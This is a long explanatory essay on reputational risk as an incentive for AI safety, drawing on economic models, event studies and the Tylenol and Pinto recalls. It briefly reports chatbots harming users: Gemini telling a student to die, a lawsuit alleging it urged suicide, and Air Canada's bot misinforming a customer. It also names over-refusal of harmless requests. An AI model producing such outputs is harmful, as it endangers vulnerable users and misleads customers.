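# Reputational Risk as a Safety Mechanism for AI Companies, and What It Misses

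## How fear of bad press can make a company careful

Reputational risk is the danger that a company will lose money because people stop trusting it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) feel this risk most when they release a new model, and they have sometimes delayed, limited or withdrawn one because a public failure would embarrass them. For some harms, this pressure works as a safety measure, though nobody designed it as one. Fear of a scandal similarly gives a carmaker a reason to test its brakes.

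Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in November 2024 suggest that the pressure is uneven. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pair them in *Whose Risks Count?*, a study of AI incidents and company filings.

A 29-year-old student in Michigan was using Gemini, Google's chatbot, for homework on the problems of ageing adults when it called the student a burden on society and ended its message with "Please die. Please." The student felt scared for more than a day, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. The student's sister, who was sitting nearby, worried about how the message might affect someone who was alone and already considering self-harm. Google replied that the message broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. Some forum users suspected the student of manipulating the chatbot, which the student denied.

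The other incident concerns changes to Google's algorithms. On 15 November the journalist Bahadır Özgür wrote on social media that these changes had cut reader traffic to Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and their revenue by about as much. The figure appears in *Google restrictions threaten independent media in Turkey, spark backlash*, published by Duvar English, which had an interest in the dispute as the sister site of Gazete Duvar, one of the affected outlets. The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, later associated algorithm updates with falls of up to 80%, but it dates those updates from August 2024 to March 2025. The outlets' *An open letter to protest Google's 'destructive' algorithm for independent news outlets* described one collapse that began in October and lasted about a month, and another from the end of January. Google told Reuters that its changes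 do not target individual websites and that it would never manipulate results to disadvantage a viewpoint, according to *Turkey's independent news websites face closure risk after Google changes* (Hayatsever and Erkoyun, 2025). By then Gazete Duvar had announced its closure, which it blamed on inflation as well as the algorithm.

The Gemini story spread because reporters could quote the whole message and readers could see what was wrong with it without an explanation. The Turkish story had no such quotation. To tell it, a reporter needs traffic statistics, an account of how Google chooses which articles to show, and an estimate of what would have happened without the changes, and must also report a denial from Google, the only company that could settle the matter. The story still reached the international press, and *Turkey: Google's Algorithm Changes Threaten Independent Media* (International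 Press Institute, 2025) urged Google to reverse the changes immediately.

### Six steps from a failure to a careful release

For bad press to make a company careful, six things have to happen:

1. A failure occurs.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone publishes it.
4. Readers can trace it to a particular company.
5. People whose trust the company needs turn away: customers cancel, investors sell, engineers take jobs elsewhere, partners ask for better terms.
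6. Managers foresee all this before the next release and spend time or money to prevent it.

The earlier steps punish a company for harm that has already happened. Only the last step, in which managers expect that punishment and act to avoid it, protects anyone. Google's managers did this in 2022, when they held back a chatbot partly because they feared its mistakes would damage the company's reputation. The less likely each earlier step is, the smaller the loss managers expect. Suppose there is an 80% chance that outsiders notice a failure, and that publication, tracing and loss of trust each have an 80% chance of following the step before. A manager who would lose $100 million if all four happened should expect to lose about $41 million.

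People often cannot trace a harm to the company behind the AI system. A victim of a deepfake fraud sees the fake video but not the name of the company whose model produced it. Allmendinger and colleagues found that 1,706 of 3,828 recorded incidents involving malicious actors and misuse had no company listed as the system's provider or deployer.

Failures that become public and are linked to a company often damage its reputation. In *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of documented failures of language-model applications, reputational damage is the main harm to the organisation running the system in almost 90% of cases. About a fifth of those cases had severe consequences, and often the organisation took the system offline, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay and the parcel carrier DPD did with its customer-service bot. The collection leaves out failures that nobody noticed or documented, so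 the 90% figure does not show how often failures in general damage a company's reputation.

The Turkish incident got through the early steps and then stalled. Journalists noticed the problem because they watch their own traffic, and they published reports that named Google. But they could not take their business elsewhere. Hayatsever and Erkoyun explain that independent outlets in Turkey depend heavily on revenue from Google because private companies are reluctant to advertise on their sites. Readers had little chance of noticing an article that Google did not show them.

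### What counts as reputation, and who can take it away

Reputation here means the future profit a company earns because customers, investors, staff and partners trust it. A company that many people dislike has lost no reputation in this sense if nobody stops dealing with it. The reputational penalty is what a company loses after a failure because people trust it less, on top of fines, compensation and repair costs. For example, Air Canada had to pay only US$482 plus legal costs after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about a refund, but *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) describes a notable loss of public trust in the brand and its automated services. The reputational penalty is whatever Air Canada lost in later bookings as a result.

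A third party is someone whom a product harms but who does not buy from, invest in or work with the company. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. A crash could have injured pedestrians as well as the people who chose the car. The paper's AI example is software that courts buy to estimate whether a defendant is dangerous. If the software is biased, it harms defendants, who can't stop buying it because they never bought it. This matters for the fifth step, and a VoxEU column on fines for corporate wrongdoing suggests how much. When a firm had wronged its own customers or investors, its share price fell by about nine times the fine on average, but the announcement had no effect on the price when the firm had wronged only third parties.

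A visible failure is one that outsiders can see, describe in one story and trace to one company. The Gemini message meets all three conditions. Diffuse harm is spread over many people, each of whom loses little or cannot show what caused the loss. Askell and colleagues mention a decline in trust in online sources, for which it would be hard to hold any one company responsible. Delayed harm appears long after the release that caused it. In the extreme case, it falls on future generations, who cannot penalise anyone.

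The Turkish incident fits none of these terms exactly. The outlets lost a great deal, and because they received advertising money from Google, they were closer to partners than to third parties. The harm to them still counts as diffuse because they could not prove its cause, and the harm to their readers does because each reader lost only some of the news.

### How researchers price lost trust and record failures

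Economists usually estimate the cost of bad news with an event study, a method that infers the cost from unusual movements in a company's share price. MacKinlay (1997) sets out the procedure in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*. The researcher picks an event window, often the day of the announcement and the day after. From an earlier period, for instance the preceding 120 trading days, the researcher estimates how the share normally moves with the market as a whole, and uses this to predict its return in the window as if there had been no news. The difference is the abnormal return:

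abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a company's share price usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and the market falls 1% on the day of a scandal, the share's expected return is −1.2%. A fall of 5.2% would then mean an abnormal return of −4%, or a $2 billion loss for a company worth $50 billion. If investors expect the company to pay $500 million in fines, compensation and repairs, the remaining $1.5 billion is an estimate of the reputational penalty.

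*Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, examined firms that had misstated their accounts. They lost 38% of their market value on average when the news came out. About a quarter of that loss was the price returning to where honest accounts would have put it. Expected legal penalties made up 8.8% of the loss, and the paper attributed the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation. The reputational penalty in such studies is whatever remains after the other items are subtracted, so it includes any error in estimating them. The method also assumes that investors judge the news correctly and quickly. It works only for companies with traded shares, which limits its use for AI. Allmendinger and colleagues had to leave private companies out of their comparison with securities filings, although the records link OpenAI alone to more incidents than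 any listed company except Alphabet.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and an incident database is a public collection of such events, compiled mostly from news reports. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, using aviation as the model. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that aviation became safe by archiving and studying its accidents. A typical record in the database is short. *Incident 845*, on the Gemini message, gives a date, a two-sentence description, the alleged developer, the people harmed, a link to the conversation and two news reports. People select the incidents for this database and for a second collection, the AIAAIC Repository, while a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gathers news reports automatically. After removing duplicates,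 Allmendinger and colleagues counted 9,001 incidents across the three between January 2016 and September 2026. They warn that the databases omit incidents the media don't cover and over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. McGregor had hoped that companies would contribute their own incidents, but few do, since a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. The databases are therefore useful for studying how publicised failures affect reputation, but they are a poor record of AI failures overall.

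### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

In the sixth step, managers fear blame. Preventing harm is often the best way to avoid it, but a company can also make failures harder to notice, attach disclaimers, or keep its model away from any subject that might produce a bad headline.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described this pattern in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). An auditor's primary risk is that a client's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor will lose money or standing as a result. Power argued that auditors, other professions, insurers and governments were putting more and more of their effort into managing secondary risk. One symptom was that people writing university references worried about their own exposure and wrote blander letters. This was sensible for each referee, but it made references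 less useful to everyone, and employers ended up paying consultants to find out what the letters left out.

Sometimes the two aims conflict. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation, in deep water in the Atlantic. By Power's account, calculations had shown that disposal at sea would do the least environmental harm, but Shell had failed to get this across. Campaigners organised a boycott, and Shell lost money as drivers, especially in Germany, avoided its petrol stations. A manager who learned only to protect the company's reputation from this would in future choose whichever option looked cleanest, even if it did more damage.

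Power concedes that the distinction between primary and secondary risk may be artificial for an organisation whose main asset is its good name. This is partly true of an AI company with many rivals, whose customers can switch products in an afternoon. But it holds only for harms that can be traced to the company. Otherwise, the company has an incentive to spend too much on preventing embarrassing failures that do little harm, and too little on preventing serious harms that would not embarrass it. This incentive may also shape research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) raises the possibility that some kinds of safety research do more for a company's reputation than others because the public finds them more interesting.

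### Law, regulation and conscience

Reputation is rarely a company's only reason to be careful. Askell and colleagues list three outside sources of incentives to make products safe: market forces (which include reputation), liability law, and regulation. They also include the concern of people inside the company about how its products affect others. Reputation matters only if outsiders can learn what the company did. Liability requires an injured person with a claim that a court will accept, but it doesn't require press coverage. A regulator can demand tests before anything has gone wrong. An engineer with moral objections can hold up a release over a harm that no outsider would have discovered.

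In practice these pressures are hard to separate, because one failure tends to set off several of them. Bad news that drives customers away also attracts lawyers, and the lawsuit then reveals what managers knew and when, which gives the public better grounds for its judgement, as a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) points out. In March 2026 Google faced a lawsuit alleging that its chatbot, Gemini, had instructed a man to kill himself, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026). If Google now tests Gemini more carefully for such messages, an outsider cannot easily tell how much of that care is due to the press and how much to the courts. Pressure from staff also overlaps with reputation. A reputation for safety probably helps a company hire, so an engineer who objects to a release on ethical grounds is also one of the people whose trust the company needs to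 keep. The Turkish outlets said they would apply to the country's Competition Authority, which can act whether or not anyone thinks worse of Google.

A careful release is therefore weak evidence that fear of bad press restrained the company if it also had a lawsuit or a regulator to worry about. Cases in which the law required little and the company still held back are stronger evidence.

This pressure may produce enough care for some harms but not for others. By the usual standard in economics, a company takes enough care when spending one more dollar on prevention would avert less than a dollar of harm, no matter who would have suffered it. Askell and colleagues expect companies to fall short of this standard wherever harm to other people does not cause the company a loss of similar size.

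## When the threat of lost trust is enough to pay for safety

A company that fears losing trust will pay for some precautions and refuse others. Whether it pays for a precaution depends on how much profit it expects to earn later from being trusted. Economists set out this basic condition around 1980, for products whose quality buyers cannot check before they pay.

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) imagined a market without courts to enforce promises, in which managers care only about money. If a company promises high quality and delivers the bare minimum, every buyer knows by the next period, and nobody pays that company for high quality again.

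Even this punishment fails if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product. An honest company then earns nothing above its costs, so it has nothing to lose and cheating always pays. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum. Quality stays high only if the price is far enough above cost that honesty brings in a stream of profit, which a cheat would forfeit. In symbols, a company stays honest if

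QR₂ / r > QR₃ / (1 + r)

Here QR₂ is the profit an honest company earns in each period, QR₃ is the profit from a single period of cheating, and r is the interest rate per period. The left side is today's value of honest profits forever, and the right side is today's value of cheating once. At an interest rate of 5%, the company stays honest unless one period of cheating earns more than 21 times the profit of an honest period. At 50%, that threshold falls to three times.

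Carl Shapiro worked out how large the extra profit has to be. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, arrived at a formula for the price of a trustworthy product, and the journal version followed as *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983):

p(q) = c(q) + r × (c(q) − c(q₀))

Suppose a company sells one product in each period. A product of quality q costs c(q) = $100 to make, and the worst product the company could sell costs c(q₀) = $60. At 5% interest, the price p(q) has to be $102. The company would make $42 once by selling a bad product at that price. If it stays honest, it earns a $2 premium over cost on every sale, now and in future, which is also worth $42 today, so it gains nothing by cheating. The premium also repays the company for the period when nobody trusted it yet and it had to sell good products at the price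 of bad ones.

### When buyers are slow to notice

In Shapiro's model, anything that delays or blurs the discovery of poor quality has the same effect as a higher interest rate. Buyers may take a long time to notice or to change their minds, and some attributes, such as Shapiro's example of safety features, are hard to judge even after purchase. If buyers have only a one-in-ten chance of learning the true quality each period, the premium in the example rises from $2 to $20. Where buyers won't pay that much, the company has no reason to keep quality up. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, had already concluded that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a lag.

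Reputation can have some effect even when buyers aren't good judges of quality. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) models customers who judge quality imperfectly even after using the product. Better companies in the model still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others.

A minimum standard lowers the price premium needed to sustain trust. If a regulator bans every version that costs less than $80 to make, a seller who cheats saves $20 instead of $40, and the premium falls from $20 to $10. Buyers who would have preferred the cheap version are worse off because they can no longer buy it.

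### A rule for buying a precaution

In these models the company chooses its quality and buyers sooner or later find out. Safety failures depend more on luck: a careless company may get away with it, and a careful one may not. It is therefore easier to consider one precaution at a time, such as an extra month of testing before a release. A company interested only in profit buys the precaution if

C < Δp × (v × a × R + F)

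- C is the cost of the precaution.
- Δp is the amount by which it lowers the chance of a failure.
- v is the chance that a failure becomes public.
- a is the chance that people trace a public failure to the company.
- R is the future profit the company then loses because people trust it less.
- F is the legal cost the company expects from a failure.

If these losses would come t years after the spending, the company divides the right-hand side by (1 + i)^t, where i is the yearly return it requires on its money.

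The precaution is worthwhile for society if C < Δp × H, where H is the harm a failure does to everyone. H does not appear in the company's rule, so the size of the harm affects the company's decision only if worse harms are more likely to become public, are easier to trace, or lead to a greater loss of trust or higher legal costs.

The table applies both tests to three cases with invented figures. In each case, the precaution costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a failure by 0.1, R is $400 million, and the company expects no legal cost.

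| | Visible harm | Diffuse harm | Embarrassing output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a failure (H) | $500m | $500m | $1m |
| Chance it becomes public (v) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chance people trace it (a) | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Delay before trust falls | none | 8 years, at 12% | none |
| Most the company would pay | $34.2m | $0.3m | $34.2m |
| Value to society | $50m | $50m | $0.1m |
| Does the company buy it? | yes | no | yes |
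| Is it worth buying? | yes | yes | no |

The company makes the right decision about the visible harm, although it would turn down a $40 million precaution that was also worth having. It also spends $10 million guarding against the embarrassing output, which spares the public only $100,000 of harm.

The diffuse harm is as large as the visible one, but the company would pay about a hundredth as much to prevent it. Most of the difference comes from the low chances of publicity and tracing, which alone would cut the amount the company would pay from $34.2 million to $0.8 million. The eight-year delay alone would cut it only to $13.8 million, and the company would still buy the precaution. If the harm itself also arrives eight years late, society might discount it too, but even at a 12% discount rate, preventing it is worth about $20 million, twice the cost of the precaution.

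Using the same R for every case overstates the company's incentive to take precautions in the diffuse case. If the victims are all third parties, R may be near zero, as the VoxEU column on fines suggests. Large legal costs could make up the difference. If they also came eight years late, the company would need to expect about $240 million in legal costs per failure before it bought the precaution.

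A company can also save money by making failures less visible. If a failure has a 20% chance of happening and the other figures are the same as in the visible case, halving that chance is worth $34.2 million to the company. Halving the chance that anyone hears about the failure is worth the same amount but prevents no harm. For the same reason, a company may avoid running tests whose results might leak.

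### Do widely sold products need liability law?

If market pressure were strong enough, a company would take care even if F were zero. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argued that this is often nearly true for widely sold products, and that letting customers sue the manufacturer may then do more harm than good.

They counted only the safety that lawsuits add to what customers and regulators already bring about. The press is eager to report defects in popular products, and large companies have more sales to lose. Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports in the mid-1980s that its cars accelerated without warning, even though a government study later blamed the drivers. A good safety record can also let a company charge more, as Volvo does, apparently because buyers think its cars are safe. Regulators also watch popular products most closely.

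Polinsky and Shavell looked at industries in which lawsuits had multiplied. Liability and defence costs for makers of small aircraft rose about ninefold from the 1970s to the 1980s, but researchers found no fall in fatal accidents that they could link to the increase. Studies of cars and of a childhood vaccine also found no measurable benefit. For every dollar that reached a victim, the two sides together spent more than a dollar on legal expenses.

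Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the argument has limits. They expect customers to react weakly, or not at all, when losses are small, rare, hard to trace, delayed by years or concealed. They also see a stronger case for liability when a company harms third parties, such as fishermen after an oil spill.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), Goldberg and Zipursky replied that Polinsky and Shavell demanded statistical proof of liability law's benefits but accepted anecdotes about markets. They also pointed out that customers take time to learn of a danger. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall.

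Their other main objection was that publicity, regulation and lawsuits reinforce one another. If lawsuits supply some of the facts that make news, the market pressure that Polinsky and Shavell observed came partly from the law they wanted to cut back, and would weaken without that law. Goldberg and Zipursky also cited a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives of large firms and found that liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, although the law often gave designers no clear direction.

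In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) replied to their critics that they had never proposed ending liability for all widely sold products. They noted that the critics had cited no study in which liability reduced accident rates and had left legal costs out of the comparison. They likened the liability system to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn. As a cheaper way to strengthen market pressure, they suggested a public, up-to-date database of product problems, which the US government was then building.

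The few available studies relied on rough data, so the lack of a measured benefit is weak evidence that there was none. Much of the dispute is about which side bears the burden of proof. Neither side expects customers to punish a harm they cannot see or trace, which is the point that matters most for AI.

### How well AI models fit

Popular chatbots resemble the products for which Polinsky and Shavell most trust the market to encourage safety. Millions of people use them, reporters readily cover their failures, and the largest developers have other products to protect. However, the safety of chatbots is harder to compare than that of those products.

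Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations. A person who has 1,000 conversations a year has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it happen that year. With 100 million such users, it would happen about 100,000 times a year, and somebody would almost certainly publish an example. Readers would then know that the failure exists, but not whether a rival's chatbot fails half or twice as often. AI users have no rating as well established as the crash-test results that car buyers can look up, so a developer that makes such failures rarer may win few customers by doing so.

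Other differences between models are obvious within minutes. If one chatbot can fix a piece of code and another cannot, the customer knows which to pay for. Customers also quickly notice over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, so they can punish too much caution more easily than too little.

Someone who uses a chatbot at home can easily switch to another, but a business that has built its software around one model must first test and adapt that software. Third parties, such as the victims of a deepfake fraud, have no product to switch from, and Polinsky and Shavell's argument against liability does not extend to them.

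*The Uneasy Case* also relies heavily on regulation in its argument. When the article appeared, the division of the US Food and Drug Administration that reviews medicines had about 3,000 employees and a yearly budget of about $760 million, and new drugs generally went through several phases of trials. No US agency examines general-purpose AI models on that scale before release.

Goldberg and Zipursky's point about lag applies with some force to AI companies, because they replace their models often. By the time a slow harm comes to light, the model that caused it may be off the market, and customers may care more about how its successor behaves. Goldberg and Zipursky's hope that lawsuits will fill the gap is less secure, because, as Polinsky and Shavell observe, the missing information that leads buyers to undervalue a precaution can also mislead a court. Someone who cannot show that a model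 caused a loss will struggle to win compensation, so F may be close to zero for the very harms that do little damage to trust in a company. Courts could also err in the other direction. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that liability law biased against unfamiliar risks will discourage new products, including some that are safer than those they would replace.

Klein and Leffler's condition also requires the company to expect enough future profit to be worth protecting. A company that loses money today can meet this requirement if investors value it for what it may earn later. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download, and has nothing else to sell, has little future profit to lose. A company that believes the coming year will decide who leads the market may put little value on later trust, as if r were very high.

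Market pressure is most likely to make AI companies careful enough when a failure is easy to recognise and hurts paying customers who can leave. Even then, the information may be poor. Arbel (2019) argues that distortions in reputational information call for great caution before letting reputation replace the law.

### When rivals share a reputation

So far we have assumed that each company has its own reputation. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers cannot tell which company made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales. Buyers sometimes avoid the other companies even when they know which one was at fault. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the founding chairman of the US nuclear operators' safety body said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

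*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008), which quotes that remark, measured the effect in the US chemical industry. After each of 92 accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000, it tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days. At first, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Then, in December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Over the next five years, an average accident, though far smaller than Bhopal, lowered those companies' share prices by about 1.1%.

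The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety codes, plant tours and advertising that its trade association made a condition of membership. From 1990, the losses that one company's accident caused to others became negligible. Barnett and King checked whether this was because memories of Bhopal had faded and found no significant sign of it. The losses fell because accidents at member companies now did less damage to other companies. They suggest that openness about risks and quick, coordinated responses reassured people. But earlier studies had found that members cut their pollution no faster than other companies. The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation, but there is no clear evidence that it made the plants cleaner.

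The precaution rule shows why companies might want such an arrangement. Suppose a failure at any one of five AI companies costs each of them $40 million in lost trust. A $10 million precaution that lowers one company's chance of failure by 0.1 saves that company only $4 million, so the company won't buy it. But the precaution saves the five companies $20 million in total. If all five agreed to buy it, each would spend $10 million and save $20 million. They would also have a reason to check that nobody cheated.

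Without an agreement, companies may rely on one another to be careful. Baniak and Grajzl (2012), in *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects*, analysed an industry of identical companies in which each further accident hurts all of them more than the one before. A company with careful rivals expects few other accidents, so one of its own would do less damage, and it may skip the precaution. Every company takes care when the shared losses are very large, and none does when they are very small. In between, some take care and the rest rely on them. Baniak and Grajzl show that a shared reputation can make up for weak liability law, but in other conditions it moves companies away from the level of care that is best for society.

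*The benefit of collective reputation* considers two companies that sell under one brand and that customers cannot tell apart. Each is tempted to free-ride on the other's investment in the long run, but this is partly offset because each also has less to gain in the short run from exploiting the brand's good name.

AI companies partly share a reputation. When Gemini told a student to die, Google's rivals could hope to pick up its customers, or fear that parents would keep their children away from all chatbots. That fear is plausible. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman, which found that when Ford or Chrysler began a recall, General Motors lost more than the company at fault. AI companies probably share the damage most when people blame a harm on "AI" because they cannot name a company. For such harms, rivals have a reason to exchange safety research and agree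 on common tests, since a company acting alone would not recover the cost.

Enforcing such an agreement is harder. Barnett and King point out that antitrust law often bars industry bodies from controlling and punishing their members. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, argues that an industry's reputation increasingly depends on its weakest member. In AI, the weakest member may be a company that has signed no agreement and has little reputation of its own to lose.

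## What recalls and scandals have cost companies

Under the precaution rule, a company has more reason to be careful when losing people's trust would cost it more profit. Economists have tried to measure that loss since the early 1980s, mostly with event studies of product recalls, financial misconduct and pollution. Their estimates range from zero to many times the legal penalty, and much of the difference seems to depend on who was harmed.

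### Drug and car recalls

Recalls suit event studies because a recall has a known date and direct costs that researchers can estimate, such as destroying contaminated medicine or repairing cars. They can then compare those costs with the fall in the company's market value.

Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985) made this comparison for US recalls of drugs and cars. According to an earlier version of the paper in the Federal Trade Commission's *Consumer Protection Conference* (1984), they chose these industries because both had many recalls and some data on what those recalls cost. Carmakers had important recalls far more often than drug companies, which each had only one or two a decade.

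Frequent recalls complicate the method because investors partly expect them. Each carmaker averaged two or three major recalls a year between 1967 and 1981, so the chance of one in any two-week period was about 10%. If a recall would cost shareholders $100 million and investors already allow for a 10% chance of it, the company's value is $10 million lower beforehand and falls by only the other $90 million when the recall is announced. Jarrell and Peltzman corrected for this, but the correction made little difference to their results.

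In both the drug and car industries, shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recall. Jarrell and Peltzman thought the loss might exceed the harm to society, though they had little data on indirect harm, such as injuries from a dangerous drug. Rival companies lost value too, as General Motors did after recalls by Ford or Chrysler.

Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car results and disputed them. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, studied 91 major car recalls from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983, leaving out any that the *Wall Street Journal* had hinted at beforehand. Shares fell by an average of 0.64% over the day of the announcement and the day before. They rose by 1.11% on the sixth and seventh trading days afterwards, which more than cancelled the fall. Jarrell and Peltzman had not included the sixth day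 in any of their event windows.

The rebound may be an accident, as Bromiley and Marcus acknowledge. They compared each share with its own past average and did not adjust for market movements, so a general rise in share prices would also look like a rebound. Their results by period are more informative. Investors barely reacted to car recalls except in 1977–78, when the US road safety regulator was enforcing recalls vigorously, and even then shares fell significantly only at Ford and Chrysler. Ford was in the middle of a scandal over the fuel tank of its Pinto, and Chrysler was at risk of bankruptcy.

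Bromiley and Marcus also asked what a manager would have noticed. The share price rose in about 40% of cases, and on 64% of recall days the *Wall Street Journal* carried other news about the same company. One Ford finance officer had seen the company's shares fall on the day a court acquitted it in a Pinto case, and rise after it announced a quarterly loss and a dividend cut. Managers who see only a few such cases may conclude that the share price has little to do with safety, so even a real average loss would do little to change their next decision.

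The Pinto also shows how much the incentive depended on being caught. Bromiley and Marcus estimated the following costs and gains from selling 1.5 million cars with a defect like the Pinto's:

| Millions of 1981 dollars | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by not fixing the defect | 16.5 | 34.5 |
| Gained by launching earlier | 12.4 | 20.1 |
| Paid in legal claims | 23.6 | 33.6 |
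| Net gain if there is no recall | 5.3 | 21.0 |
| Cost of a recall, including lost sales | 33.8 | 150.8 |

Without a recall, the company would have come out ahead, even though the regulator's investigation of the Pinto had found 27 deaths. Selling the defective car was profitable only if the chance of a recall was below a threshold, which ranges from about 4% (with the smallest gain and the largest recall cost) to about 62% (with the largest gain and the smallest cost). Most of this uncertainty comes from lost sales, estimated at $1 million to $98 million in profits and dealer bonuses. A manager who wanted to play down the risk could easily have found a figure to support doing nothing.

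Later studies cover more industries and leave little doubt that recalls cost shareholders money on average, at least briefly. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* examined 1,460 US recalls between 1990 and 2014 and found significant losses around the announcements. *The effect of product recall announcements on shareholder wealth* (Davidson and Worrell, 1992) found losses outside the car industry too, and larger losses when companies replaced the product or refunded the price. For meat and poultry, Pork Business' *Meat and Poultry Recalls* reports an average fall of 0.63% within five days, and 1.15% when the recall involved a health hazard.

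These results don't settle how much of the loss is reputational, since refunds also cost money. Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, used a model to separate the two and estimated that reputation makes up 8.3% of a company's value. In the model, a recall lowers the price customers will pay, and the price then recovers steadily until the next defect. Reputation still works poorly in the model, with welfare reaching only 26% of the best possible level.

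The effect on rivals is also unsettled. In the study of 1,460 recalls, rivals gained in the short term, whereas Jarrell and Peltzman found that they lost.

### Tylenol: a case that suited the mechanism

On 30 September 1982 a reporter from the *Chicago Sun-Times* asked Johnson & Johnson to comment on three deaths from cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, its best-selling painkiller. In all, seven people in the Chicago area died. The company soon learned that the poisoned capsules came from two factories, so someone had almost certainly tampered with them after they reached Chicago.

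Moore (1982) reports in *The fight to save Tylenol* that Tylenol had 35% of a $1 billion market and brought in an estimated 15–20% of Johnson & Johnson's profits. Sales initially fell by 80%. The company's chairman, James Burke, wanted to recall all the Extra-Strength capsules, but the FBI and the Food and Drug Administration advised against acting hastily. After an apparent copycat poisoning in California, the company recalled 31 million bottles and put the cost at $100 million before tax.

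TIME's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) puts the low point of Tylenol's market share at 7%. Within ten weeks the company had begun returning capsules to shelves in triple-sealed packages, and it gave away 80 million coupons worth $2.50 each. A year after the poisonings, Tylenol's share had recovered to nearly 29%.

The Tylenol recall cost Johnson & Johnson about $50 million after tax, but its shareholders lost far more. The company's shares fell about 15% within a few days, dropping seven points from just over 46. *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (1992) puts the total decline at about 29%, or $2.31 billion. The loss was surprisingly large, given that Tylenol earned at most a fifth of the company's profits. Investors may have expected Tylenol to keep growing, or feared that the damage would spread to the company's other products. According to the company's surveys,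 fewer than 1% of consumers knew that Johnson & Johnson made Tylenol before the poisonings, but more than 47% knew afterward.

Some of the decline may have come from new regulation rather than lost trust. The US government responded to the poisonings with strict packaging rules for over-the-counter medicines. The same 1992 study found that 28 other drug companies together lost about $8.68 billion in value around the proceedings on these rules, with no such fall around the poisonings themselves. Johnson & Johnson presumably also lost value because of the rules.

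Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found that the 1982 Tylenol poisonings caused a large loss specific to Johnson & Johnson, far exceeding both the direct costs and the losses it shared with other makers of painkillers. Mitchell took this as support for Klein and Leffler's theory that a valuable brand gives its owner a reason to keep quality up. Maloney (1999), in *Brand Names*, also valued the damage by the advertising that restored Tylenol's market position over the following year, which cost about as much as shareholders had lost.

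Mitchell also looked at later cases in which someone poisoned a painkiller. Only a second attack on Tylenol, in 1986, brought significant stock-market losses. Mitchell attributes this to the other brands having much less to lose. The same failure that would cost a trusted company billions may therefore do little damage to one with a weak reputation.

Johnson & Johnson lost these customers even though few of them thought it was to blame. In the surveys that Moore reports, 87% of Tylenol users said they realised the maker was not responsible for the deaths, but 61% still said they were unlikely to buy the Extra-Strength capsules again. Airlines seem to lose less when they are not at fault. Maloney and Mitchell found that an airline's shares fell after a crash that was its own fault, but little or not at all after other crashes. One plausible reason is that passengers learn little about an airline's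 next flight from a crash it did not cause. Tylenol buyers, though, had reason to worry about the next bottle until the packaging changed.

Almost everything about the case helped the mechanism work. The deaths were sudden and close together, and a medical examiner traced them to one brand within a day or so. If the capsules had slightly raised the risk of a heart attack over several years, as the painkiller Vioxx later did, doctors and buyers could not have made the connection so quickly. The victims were customers, and other customers could switch without giving anything up, because any drug company can make Tylenol's active ingredient. Two rival brands ran campaigns about safety and reported gaining ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*.

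The remedy was also obvious, and buyers could check the seals themselves. The new packaging restored trust before the danger was gone, and it did not prevent the 1986 poisoning.

Johnson & Johnson could also afford to act. Burke told Moore that the decisions would have been much tougher if Tylenol's maker had been a separate company rather than a subsidiary, and that it was hard to convince the subsidiary's managers that cost did not matter. Johnson & Johnson had many other products to protect, so it had more to gain from a reputation for putting safety first.

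### The penalty depends on who was harmed

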